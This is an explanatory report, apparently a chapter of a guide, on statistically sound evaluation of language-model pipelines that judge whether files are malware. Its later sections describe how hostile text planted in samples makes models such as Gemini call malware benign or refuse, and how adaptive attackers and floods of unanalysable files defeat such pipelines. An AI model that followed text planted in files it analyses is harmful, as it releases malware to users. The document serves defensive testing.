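| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

In this invented example, raising the minimum from 0.80 to 0.95 avoids 30 errors and gives analysts 300 more files to check, or ten for each error avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which errors are avoided. If 1% of the files are malicious, a program that calls every file benign answers every file with an error rate of only 1%, yet detects no malware. Evaluators therefore have to report error rates separately for malicious and benign files.

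Papers on selective prediction use "coverage" for the share of files that get an answer. "Answer rate" is clearer here because "coverage" is easy to confuse with the share of a file that the model has read.

Error rates are comparable only at the same answer rate. A second pipeline that answers 80% of the files with a 4% error rate is better at that answer rate than the first pipeline, which has a 5% error rate when it answers 80%. The 2% in the table is the first pipeline's error rate at a different answer rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts one system's threshold until its answer rate matches the other's. Researchers also compare the area under the curve of error rate against answer rate, where lower is better. The area includes thresholds that a team would never use, so a pipeline with a smaller area may still be worse at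 the threshold the team chooses.

Few answers remain at very high thresholds. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50 answers.

Refusals also lower the answer rate, but they depend on what the file contains, while a useful abstention depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong. Counting the two together would make a pipeline look cautious when planted text had blocked it.

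### What zero failures can prove

A pipeline that releases none of 35 malicious samples may still release some of the next hundred. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For zero failures in 35 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 8.2%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. One failure among the 299 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 trials in total, with only that one failure, to bring it below 1%. A two-sided 95% interval is stricter, with an upper bound of 10% for zero failures in 35, so a report should state which kind it uses.

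The textbook confidence interval, which adds a margin based on the normal distribution to the measured rate, is unsuitable here. With zero failures in 35 trials, the margin is also zero, which would imply certainty. *Position* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Soccio and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial probabilities. For the 40 malicious samples in 1,000 that the fail-closed pipeline released, it gives a range of about 2.9% to 5.4%.

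All of these calculations assume independent trials, and malware samples often aren't independent. Samples from one family share code, so a model that misses one may miss the others. The design effect estimates how much information the similarity removes:

design effect = 1 + (samples per family − 1) × correlation within families

If 300 samples come from 10 families, 30 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 samples then carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound is about 6.6%, rather than the 1% it would be for 300 independent samples. This is only an approximation, and the correlation has to come from earlier results because a test with no failures can't be used to estimate it.

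*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that clustering can matter even in a large test. On a general-knowledge benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, accounting for similarity within subjects changed whether the test could distinguish some closely ranked models.

A team can estimate the range by repeatedly drawing whole families at random and recalculating the score. Santos-Grueiro did this with base programs, keeping all the versions, models and repeats of each program together. However, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that such methods understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. With 10 families, adding another 30 samples from each helps much less than adding new families.

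### Comparing two versions of a pipeline

When a team changes a prompt, it should run both versions on the same samples and check which verdicts changed. This table compares the verdicts from the ordinary and sceptical prompts on the 35 modified files from ALIBI.

| | Sceptical prompt: benign | Sceptical prompt: not benign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: benign | 15 | 14 |
| Ordinary prompt: not benign | 0 | 6 |

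McNemar's test uses only the files whose outcome differed. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 14 files would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of all 14 going the same way is

p = 2 × 0.5¹⁴ ≈ 0.0001

The factor of two allows for changes in either direction. The totals alone, 29 and 15 benign verdicts, are not enough to calculate p. If 24 files had improved and 10 had got worse, the net change would also be 14, but p would be about 0.02, roughly 200 times larger. If all the changes are in the same direction, at least six are needed for p to be below 0.05.

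A small p means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the better version may still be unacceptable, as the 15 malicious files in the top-left cell show.

Running one sample several times doesn't measure the same thing as testing more samples. If a team runs 35 samples ten times each and sees no failures, the 350 runs are not 350 independent trials. If each sample always gives the same result, the upper bound on the failure rate stays at 8.2%, as if each sample had been run once. If the correlation between runs of one sample is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the runs are equivalent to about 64 independent trials and the bound is about 4.6%.

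Repeated runs show how stable the verdicts are. Sava and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite three times on 200 programs, at the setting meant to make its output least random. The runs agreed on 91% of the verdicts, and most of the disagreements involved the verdict "suspicious". Balanced accuracy varied by only 1.5 percentage points, so individual verdicts can change from run to run while the overall score stays steady. In an attack test, such changes would count as successes or failures even if the planted text had no effect.

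Instability helps an attacker who can try more than once. If a pipeline releases a particular file in 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it releases the file at least once in ten submissions is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The average over all runs would hide this, so a report should also give the share of malicious samples that the pipeline released at least once, and the number of runs per sample. For the main score, the team should decide before the test how many runs the deployed pipeline will make per sample and how it will combine them. If the pipeline will take a majority vote of three runs, the team should score only the majority verdict for each sample. If it will make a single call, the team can average each sample's results over the test runs, but can't pick the best run.

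## Choosing test samples, ground truth and attackers

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If a team tests 1,000 old, small, well-known samples, the interval describes how the pipeline would do on more samples of that kind. The score predicts performance on next month's files only if the test files, their labels and the attacks resemble what will arrive. Public benchmarks usually differ from a company's real files in all three respects, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting error rates.

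### What a CyberSOCEval score means

The malware part of *CyberSOCEval*, which Meta and CrowdStrike developed, has 609 multiple-choice questions. The developers ran Windows malware in a sandbox. For each question, the model being tested receives the log from one sample and a list of possible answers, several of which may be correct. Llama 3.2 90B, a Meta model, drafted the questions, and security experts checked every one by hand.

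A model gets credit only if it selects all the correct options and no wrong ones. In the November 2025 revision, models answered 23–34% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score between 0.6% and 4.3%, depending on how the guesser chooses the number of options. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek and included o3 and DeepSeek-R1. All predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

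Accounts that use the first version, from September 2025, give lower scores. For example, SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reports scores between the teens and the high twenties. The scores rose in October because the developers corrected the results after researchers at Microsoft reported a bug in the benchmark's code, not because the models had improved. Anyone who compares an old score for one model with a new score for another could mistake the effect of this correction for an improvement in the models.

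The scoring rule also makes the models look weaker than partial credit would. The developers' guessing calculation assumes nine options per question. If a model judges each option correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, then

share of questions fully correct = q⁹

A score of 23–34% would then correspond to a q of about 85–89%. For comparison, a model that selected nothing would classify about 74% of the options correctly, since most of them are wrong. None of these figures can be converted into a detection rate, because the benchmark contains only malware and a model that labelled every program malicious would lose no marks for it.

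Shortening the sandbox logs made little difference to the models' scores. Most models scored a couple of percentage points higher with the full log, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The developers suggest that teams with limited resources could filter their logs too. However, the shortened log keeps the sandbox's verdict, threat score and malware family name, so it still contains much of the finished analysis. The published code also filters each log before the question-writing model sees it. If the two filters are similar, the questions mainly cover what the shortened log keeps, and we can learn little from the result about how much the dropped evidence matters.

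### Exams and workflows

SentinelLABS reviewed four security benchmarks, including CyberSOCEval, and objected that they test isolated questions. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) work through queues of alerts, decide which data to fetch and try another approach when a lead fails. In a multiple-choice test, the test writer has already asked the right question and selected the evidence. The model can't request another log, and "I don't know, let me check" is never the best answer. None of the four benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect or contain an attack. SentinelLABS also said that benchmark developers rarely check for contamination, meaning test material that was already in a model's training data.

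Its summary goes too far in claiming that all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models. CyberSOCEval, as the article itself notes, scores answers with ordinary code, and Llama only helped to write the questions. Llama's involvement could still favour Llama models, as the developers acknowledge, but scoring with code avoids the larger problem of a judge that rewards answers for sounding right.

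The developers chose multiple choice because they wanted automatic, repeatable scoring and enough questions to detect moderate differences between models. They concede that this makes the test somewhat less realistic, and warn against treating a score as a prediction of performance in production. They also expect organisations to build test sets from their own data. The developers and their critics therefore disagree less than the criticism suggests. A multiple-choice exam can eliminate a model that can't read a sandbox log, but it can't show that a pipeline built around a better model would select the right code from InvoiceView.exe, reach the right verdict and route the file correctly.

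### Scoring an answer by running it

Automatic scoring can also work for tasks that aren't multiple choice. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gives an agent standard reverse-engineering tools and a compiled program that accepts only a valid password, file or serial number. The agent has to work out what the program accepts and submit an answer. A checker that the agent can't access then tries the answer on the original program. If the task is to write a serial-number generator, the checker tests it on hidden usernames, so copying one working example isn't enough. The agent decides what to examine, which is part of what SentinelLABS wants, and scoring doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's prose.

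| Model | Newly generated puzzles solved (of 12) | Public puzzles solved (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 | 1 |

David and Gervais generated the 12 puzzles from templates with fresh passwords and constants, because solutions to the public puzzles may be online. Memorising those solutions should have helped the models on the public puzzles, but all three models, which newer ones have since replaced, did worse on them. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the public puzzles were also harder. A proper check for contamination needs old and new tasks of equal difficulty.

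Each attempt was limited to five minutes. All 31 failed runs ended without a submission, and no agent ever submitted a wrong answer. The scores therefore measure speed as well as skill, and a longer limit could change the ranking. David and Gervais also say this isn't a malware benchmark. The generated puzzles have only 17 to 54 lines of source code, and solving one never requires judging whether a program is harmful.

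*BinMetric* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 1,000 questions drawn from 20 open-source projects. The tasks include reconstructing source code, recovering function names and summarising what a function does. Most answers are scored by how closely their text resembles a reference answer, so wrong answers can score well. In the task of writing assembly code (processor instructions in readable form), Llama 2 7B had the highest text-similarity score of all the models, although only 1% of its programs compiled and none worked.

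GPT-4 did best overall in that study, but newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the rankings are out of date. The scoring problem remains. A report that describes InvoiceView.exe accurately except for the password theft would share nearly all its words with a correct report. Shang and colleagues also left out obfuscated code. To check for contamination, they searched the web for exact copies of the decompiled code and removed any matches. A model might still recognise a function from its original source, since the projects include widely used ones such as OpenSSL and SQLite.

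### Where the labels come from

No test can prove that a file is malicious in the way that running a program can prove that a password works. Evaluators therefore often take their labels from antivirus engines, which disagree with each other. Sava and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least ten engines on VirusTotal detected it and benign if none did, and dropped files with one to nine detections. Dropping those files makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, because they are likely to include many that a real pipeline would struggle with.

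Zero detections is weak evidence that a new file is harmless. No engine on VirusTotal had detected macOS.Gaslight when SentinelLABS wrote about it, so a zero-detection rule would have labelled it benign and counted a correct detection as a false positive. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such gaps partly to security companies sharing only older or partial detection logic through services like VirusTotal, as they tend to do because their newest methods give them a competitive advantage.

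Wrong labels also limit how low a false-positive rate a test can show. Suppose 100 of 20,000 supposedly benign files are malware that every engine missed. A perfect pipeline would flag all 100 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. To demonstrate a rate of 0.001%, a team needs benign labels that are wrong less often than that, so someone has to examine every apparent false alarm.

Expert review is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. Raff and colleagues say that an experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, while a radiologist reads a scan in roughly 1 to 16 minutes. Three of the five authors of their position paper work at CrowdStrike, but the time estimates come from published studies of analysts' work. At eight hours per file, confirming 600 labels would take one person 4,800 hours, or more than two years. Even after a detailed examination, skilled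 analysts may disagree.

Reviewing only the files on which the pipeline and the label disagree saves time but biases the result. Each corrected label turns an apparent error into a correct verdict, while files on which both are wrong are never reviewed, so the score can only go up. Analysts should also review a random sample of the files on which the two agree, without seeing the pipeline's verdict or the label. If two analysts still disagree about a file after discussion, it belongs in a separate "disputed" group with its own results.

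Constructed samples have known ground truth, because whoever plants a backdoor knows it is there, but they are less varied than real malware. It makes sense to use constructed samples to measure whether the reasons in a report are correct, and real malware to estimate how often the pipeline misses it.

Harmless files are also hard to share, because copyright prevents researchers from publishing a collection of commercial software, as Raff and colleagues point out. Open-source programs are easier to share, but a detector trained only on them may fail on proprietary software, including some of the world's most widely used programs, and a test made up only of open-source programs would not reveal those failures. Sava and colleagues published the hashes (digital fingerprints) of their files, which let VirusTotal subscribers retrieve the same files while they remain available. A company can also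 test a detector on commercial software it already licenses, using its own machines, but outsiders then can't check the result.

### Choosing the files

The malware should be newer than the model's training data. Evaluators should date each sample by when a security service first saw it, because the malware's author can forge the date stored in the file. The harmless files should come from the same months, or the model could separate the two groups by age. If an agent can search the web, evaluators also have to block or log searches for the sample's hash, because the agent may otherwise find a published analysis and repeat it.

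Test sets become outdated. Raff and colleagues argue that attackers refine their methods every day, so a fixed benchmark encourages developers to fit their systems to one moment in the past. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset*, a news report on the paper, concludes that an older benchmark is a poor guide to how well a system will perform. A model update may also include training data from after the samples appeared. Teams therefore need a steady supply of new files and should keep some old ones to compare results over time.

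New samples can still be close copies of old ones. If developers adjust a prompt using ten samples from one malware family and test it on ten more from the same family, the score will overstate how well the pipeline handles unfamiliar malware. All samples from a family should go either to the developers or into the final test. Nobody outside the provider knows exactly which families were in the model's training data, so recall on families first seen after the training cutoff should be reported separately.

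The developers also shouldn't see the final test files while adjusting the pipeline. Sava and colleagues used 200 files to tune the rule that selects code, another 200 to choose the remaining settings, and 600 for a final test that they ran once per model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model they used to choose the settings, had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on the second set and 0.73 on the final one. Some of that drop could be chance, but a drop is expected when a team chooses settings that suit a particular set of files. The study doesn't describe separating the files by date or malware family, so its results don't show how much accuracy would fall on newer or unfamiliar malware.

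A test set needs difficult legitimate files as much as it needs new malware. In the final test by Sava and colleagues, 31% of the files were installers or had been packed or protected against analysis. These files were about as common among harmless samples (33%) as among malicious ones (29%), but they accounted for 44% of the missed malware and 44% of the false alarms, averaged across the eight models. If a test compared packed malware with simple, unpacked utilities, a model could do well by treating every packed file as malicious. The harmless half should therefore include installers, packed commercial software, remote-support programs and security tools.

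File size can also reveal whether a file is malicious. Sava and colleagues spread their files evenly over five size groups, but they set the group boundaries separately for malicious and harmless files. In the full collection, the median harmless file was 682 KB and the median malicious file was 354 KB. Using the same boundaries for malicious and harmless files would fix this.

The test also has to include the file formats the pipeline will receive. Sava and colleagues excluded programs built with Microsoft's .NET platform and any file from which their tools could not extract a usable function. This is reasonable when comparing models on the same evidence, but a deployed pipeline has to handle whatever files arrive. If extraction fails, the file should stay in the test as a non-answer. The malware in CyberSOCEval ran on 32-bit Windows 7, so a company that mostly uses newer systems, Macs or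 Linux servers would need samples for those as well.

### Testing with hostile versions

An evaluator can measure the effect of planted text by preparing three versions of each sample. The figures below are invented.

| Version | What the evaluator changed | Detected, of 200 malicious samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 170 |
| Harmless text | Added neutral text | 164 |
| Hostile text | Added hostile text of the same length in the same place | 110 |

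The hostile content accounts for the drop from 164 detections to 110. The earlier drop of six could come from the extra text, the rebuilding of the file or chance. An evaluator without the middle version would attribute all 60 lost detections to the attack. The control programs in RARE-Bench also help prevent this mistake.

All three versions must do the same thing when they run. If the change breaks the malware, a "benign" verdict may be correct. To catch obvious damage, the evaluator can run each version in an isolated sandbox and compare the files it touches, the servers it tries to contact and the programs it starts.

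Harmless programs need the same three versions. Otherwise a defence that blocks every file containing text addressed to an AI tool would get a perfect score, even though it would cause false alarms in use. The correct outcome is also less obvious when a harmless program contains hostile text, so the team has to decide beforehand whether to release such a file or hold it for an analyst.

Evaluators should hide some types of attack from the developers until the final test. For example, the developers might work with planted commands and oversized files, while the evaluators hold back false product descriptions, fake tool errors and text that provokes refusals. If the pipeline resists 95% of the familiar attacks but only 20% of the hidden ones, its defences probably depend on the examples the developers saw. Holding back only new wordings of a familiar attack is a weaker test. Once the developers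 have seen the results for a hidden type, the evaluators need a new one for the next round.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack uses the same prepared changes against every pipeline. It is easy to repeat and makes comparisons fair. An adaptive attacker watches how a pipeline responds and changes the attack accordingly, as real malware authors can. Crawford and McClure used adaptive attacks against their trained classifier.

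If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, and A is the set of all attacks available to the adversary, then

vulnerability = maximum of s(a) over all a in A ≥ s(fixed attack)

A fixed attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the pipeline's vulnerability, apart from sampling error. If it works on 3% of samples, another attack might work on 80%. In ALIBI, for example, the most effective version of the false story fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro on more than twice as many files as the least effective.

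An adaptive test usually raises the lower bound on attack success, but it can't show that no better attack exists. If evaluators try 20 attacks and report the most successful, part of its lead may be luck, so they should measure that attack again on fresh samples.

An upper bound on risk has to come from the pipeline's design. For example, an authorisation check outside the model can block an agent from ever contacting an outside server. No comparable rule guarantees that a model will judge a file correctly, so the risk of a wrong verdict has no such bound.

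The result also depends on the query budget, the number of times the attacker may submit a file to the pipeline. Suppose each new variation has a 2% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent:

success within 10 attempts = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

success within 100 attempts = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An attacker who learns from each response would probably succeed sooner. Evaluators should report how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, and say what the attacker sees after each attempt. A confidence score and an explanation reveal more than the word "blocked". Hiding them from whoever submits a file makes it harder for attackers to adapt, and the company's analysts can still see them.

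If the pipeline uses an openly downloadable model, an attacker can practise on a private copy as often as they like, even when submissions to the pipeline are limited. Evaluators should state whether they allowed this and how much the attacker knew about the prompt, the extraction tools and the routing rules. Giving the attacker full knowledge is a sensible worst case, because a defence that works only while it is secret may fail after one leak. Evaluators should run these tests on an isolated copy of the pipeline, and they can report the type of attack and its success rate without publishing working examples.

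### After a model update

Replacing only the model can change many verdicts. Under identical instructions and limits, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B gave the same verdict on only 48.2% of the 600 files that Sava and colleagues used. GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 78.3%. Repeated runs of one model agreed on 91% in a smaller test, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Two versions of the same model may agree more often than these pairs, but a team can't assume that they will.

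A new version can also change parts of the pipeline that a test of the model alone would miss. It may refuse different files, use a format that the parser can't read, split code into more tokens so that less of a large file fits, or choose different tools. Suppose an update raises recall from 90% to 94% on completed analyses, but non-answers on malware rise from 1% to 8%:

before: 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% of malware caught

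after: 0.92 × 0.94 = 86.5% of malware caught

The new model is better at reading malware, yet a fail-open pipeline would release more of it.

Providers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and Sava and colleagues warn that such updates may alter their results. Where a provider offers dated versions, a team can stay on one until it has tested the next. Repeating Sava and colleagues' whole evaluation would take tens of thousands of calls per model, too many for a daily check. The team could instead run a few dozen fixed samples every day and the full test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the extraction tools. The daily run would catch a sudden rise in refusals, but probably not a drop in recall of two or three points.

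The new test should also include attacks that worked on the old model. If they now fail, the new model may be more resistant, or the attacks may have suited only the old one. Only another round with adaptive attackers can help the team tell which is true. The team should also rerun the ordinary samples after adding a defence because, as Raff and colleagues warn, retraining a classifier on attacks can make it misclassify files it used to get right.

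## Deciding how far to trust a pipeline

A team should decide separately what each of a pipeline's verdicts can trigger, because the same test results can justify one use and rule out another. When Microsoft tested Project Ire on files its other systems couldn't classify, 89% of the files Ire flagged were malicious, which may be good enough to block such files until an analyst can review them. But the published rates imply that about half of the files Ire called benign were malicious too, so releasing files on that verdict would be reckless.

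| Role | Costliest error | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a file to an analyst | The analyst accepts an invented behaviour, or never learns of a real one | Claim precision and recall on files that experts have analysed, with and without planted text |
| Ordering a queue | Malware goes to the end, where nobody reaches it in time | Share of malware in the part of the queue that analysts get through, at the real base rate, before and after hostile changes |
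| Blocking a file | The pipeline stops legitimate software that many people need | False-positive rate on the organisation's own software, including installers and packed programs, and a quick way to undo a block |
| Releasing a file without review | Malware reaches a user and nobody looks at it again | Upper bound on the wrongful-release rate, counting non-answers, on new malware families and under adaptive attack |

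These requirements rest on a judgement about how much harm each error does, and no study has tested them as a set. Ordering a queue seems to be the safest role after explanation, but only if analysts reach the end of the queue. If they have time for 200 of 1,000 files and users can open the other 800 in the meantime, the pipeline is in effect releasing those 800.

If a pipeline receives 10,000 files a day and 1% are malicious, it needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01% to block no more than one harmless file a day. To support that claim, the team would need to test about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm. To release no more than one malicious file a month, the pipeline needs a wrongful-release rate of about 1 in 3,000. Supporting that would take about 9,000 independent malicious samples without a wrongful release, and ALIBI's main test had 35. Even a test with 9,000 samples would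 support the claim only for the kinds of attack it included.

### Why a reviewer may not catch the error

Teams often plan to have a person review the model's verdicts, but that person can correct only the verdicts on files they receive. Most of the malware that Gemini confidently cleared in ALIBI would not have reached analysts in a pipeline that sends them only doubtful files. Raff and colleagues suggest giving simpler cases to AI and harder ones to people. This could save a lot of expert time, but malware authors can try to make a hard case look simple.

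Analysts may also accept a wrong verdict that they do see. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two errors this bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, such as a report that InvoiceView.exe is part of a password manager. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem, such as password theft, because the tool's report didn't flag it.

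The arithmetic of a second check depends on whether the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose the model misses 10% of malware and an analyst working alone would miss 20%. If the errors are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

If seeing the word "benign" leads the analyst to accept 70% of the model's misses, both miss

0.10 × 0.70 = 7%

These rates are invented, because there appears to be no controlled experiment on automation bias among malware analysts. The evidence comes from other fields, including aviation and medical diagnosis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so we can't apply a figure from a hospital to a security team. Warning analysts about the bias may not be enough. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which it persisted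 after people were trained on the risks of AI.

### What happens when analysts use AI

Raff and colleagues also cite a study as showing that security professionals with generative AI performed no better than learners without it. The study doesn't support this, though Help Net Security repeated the claim. In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues watched 37 beginners attempt 51 exercises in finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. They excluded anyone with much experience, so the study had no professionals to compare with the beginners.

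The study also wasn't an experiment on AI. Twelve of the 37 participants chose to use language models while searching for information, with mixed success, and the interviewers gave everyone a hint every ten minutes. Mattei and colleagues show in detail where beginners get stuck, but their results provide little evidence about whether AI helps a working analyst.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, which found a benefit from using a language model. In it, 24 experts and 24 novices each reverse engineered two programs of similar difficulty, with a language model available for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers scored the written explanations from 0 to 8 and divided each score by the time taken to get a rate of understanding.

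With the model, novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a 98% gain before rounding. Their assisted rate was not significantly different from the experts', but the groups were so small that a real gap could have gone undetected. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the novices' unassisted rate as 0.06, which would make the gain only about 17%.

Experts gained almost nothing from the tool overall. They got through four functions containing standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but took at least three times as long on two custom ones. A team of experienced analysts therefore has reason to test the tool on its own work before counting on any time savings.

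Ten of the write-ups done with AI contained a mistake about what the program did, as did ten done without it. However, three participants described a security flaw that didn't exist, and the model had suggested it in all three cases. They spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned. These are errors of commission in reverse engineering, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

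The participants used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that newer ones have since replaced. None of the programs was malicious or obfuscated, and none contained text planted to mislead the model. The study therefore can't show how often an analyst would believe a false story that a model repeats.

The design of the report may matter as much as the model. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was much easier than doing the task alone. A malware report that links each claim to the function that supports it should be easier to check than a fluent paragraph. Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Both ideas come from outside malware analysis. The second also uses up much of the time the pipeline was meant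 to save, so a team might reserve it for a random sample of files and for decisions to release a file.

### Letting rules make the decision

If neither the model nor a hurried reviewer is reliable enough, ordinary software could make the final decision. This works well for tool use, where a fixed rule can forbid an action regardless of what the model proposes. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a separate study from ALIBI, tested whether it also works for verdicts.

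In MARS, the model lists claims about a file and gives each one a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then scores the list:

score = sum over claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

A file that scores below a set threshold is labelled benign, one that scores at least twice the threshold is labelled malicious, and anything between is labelled suspicious. Suppose a model makes two claims about InvoiceView.exe: suspicious use of system functions (weight 2.2, severity 4, multiplier 1.25) and a network address (weight 1.0, severity 3, multiplier 1.0). The score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 3.75, so the file is labelled suspicious under the threshold of 3.025 that Choi set for the model GLM-5.2. If the model also accepts the program's description of itself and records a benign indicator (weight −1.5, severity 3), the score falls to 2.25 and the file is labelled benign.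 The formula works correctly both times, but the planted description changes the verdict because the model writes the claims that the formula scores.

Choi compared this method with asking the model directly for a verdict. The test used 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious, and six models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Gemma4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-397B. Several of these models now have newer versions. Both methods used the same static evidence, without decompiled code. Choi counted a "suspicious" verdict on malware as correct.

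The direct verdict was more accurate than scoring claims for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Choi also ran three of the models ten times on about 60 files. For every model and platform, direct verdicts were at least as consistent as claim scoring in whether they raised an alarm.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the models read code. A simple classifier that used only a file's processor type, size, randomness, packing and signature status reached 93.6% balanced accuracy on the Windows files, compared with an average of 92.4% for the models' direct verdicts. In this collection, 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, but only 14% of the 64-bit ones were. The direct method still led on average when Choi compared programs of the same type, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than either score. A third baseline, which applied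 fixed rules without any model, caught 51% of the Windows malware and none of the Linux malware.

Choi also made four fixed changes to the stored evidence for 182 of the files and reran three of the models. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of malware flagged.

| Change to the evidence | Rules without a model | Direct verdict | Scored claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed telltale fields | −34.1 | −10.0 | −29.2 |
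| Added harmless-looking material | 0 | −4.4 | +0.4 |
| Added text resembling instructions | 0 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Added a large volume of unrelated material | 0 | +3.0 | +3.7 |

Only the first row and the 4.4-point drop are clearly more than chance. Removing the telltale fields hurt the scored claims about three times as much as the direct verdicts. None of the added text affected the rules without a model, but they caught only 34% of this malware before the fields were removed and none afterward.

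The averages don't show one serious failure. When the evidence contained instruction-like text, scoring Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims no longer flagged 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before, while scoring GLM-5.2's claims still flagged all 64. When the evidence contained unrelated material and the models gave direct verdicts, the share of harmless files correctly cleared fell by 5.5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Choi changed the extracted evidence, not the programs, so an attacker might find some of these changes impractical. Choi also used no adaptive attacks, so an attacker who knew the scoring rules might do better.

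A team can recalculate verdicts from the recorded claims. Choi reproduced all 9,456 archived verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. Applying a different scoring policy to the same records changed about half of the labels. A team can therefore correct a bad policy without calling the model again, but it also has to test the policy as carefully as the model. Choi recommends the direct verdict when a team needs only a label.

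Rules may be more useful for limiting what a verdict can do than for calculating it. For example, no wording in the sample can change a rule against releasing files with low coverage. MARS didn't test this kind of rule.

### Adding a second model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model releases 20% of hostile files and their errors are independent, 4% get past both. If the second model releases 90% of the hostile files that the first released, 18% get past both, so adding it barely helps. A team has to run the second model on the hostile files the first released to measure this overlap, because the models' separate scores don't show it.

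ALIBI provides some evidence for the idea. Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 gave a "benign" verdict to any of the files that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a pipeline that released a file only if Gemini and one of the others both called it benign would have released none of them. But the researchers chose the planted story for its effect on Gemini. All three models read the same text, so a malware author could look for a version that works on two of them. Nobody appears to have tested an attack developed against two models at once.

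A shared extraction tool can also make every model fail at once. In MARS, 11 malicious files produced no usable verdict from any of the six models, with either method, because the extraction tool did not limit the total size of the evidence it gathered, which ranged from 2.9 to 25.2 MB for these files. Ten of the files were Linux programs, or 3.4% of the Linux malware. A fail-open pipeline would have released all 11 files, no matter how many of the models it consulted.

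Asking the same model to check its own claims is weaker still. MARS has an optional second pass that does this, and Choi warns that the two passes' errors may be correlated. The scoring formula ignored the second pass's results, so the study doesn't show whether using them would have improved the verdicts. The best second check uses evidence the first one didn't, such as a record of what the program did when it ran.

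### The cost of holding files

Holding non-answers for review protects users but takes analysts' time:

analyst hours per day = files per day × non-answer rate × minutes per review / 60

If a pipeline receives 10,000 files a day and fails to give an answer for 0.5% of them, analysts have 50 files to review. At 20 minutes each, which is only enough for a quick look, that takes about 17 hours a day, or about two analysts working eight-hour shifts. At a non-answer rate of 5%, they have 500 files to review, which takes about 167 hours, or 21 analysts.

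An attacker could cause this increase by sending 450 extra files a day that the pipeline can't analyse. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay. This is a judgement rather than a report of an observed attack, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. The extra files could help the attacker by delaying the file that matters or putting the team under pressure to relax the rule, even if they don't directly get any file released.

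The pipeline therefore needs a faster independent check before files reach an analyst. It can check whether the file exactly matches a verified copy of known software, run conventional antivirus rules, and then use a sandbox. MARS took roughly three to four minutes per file when it used sandbox evidence, including the model's work. At four minutes each, 500 files a day would need about 33 hours of machine time, which two machines could handle. If these checks settled 90% of the files, the analysts would be back to about 17 hours of work a day.

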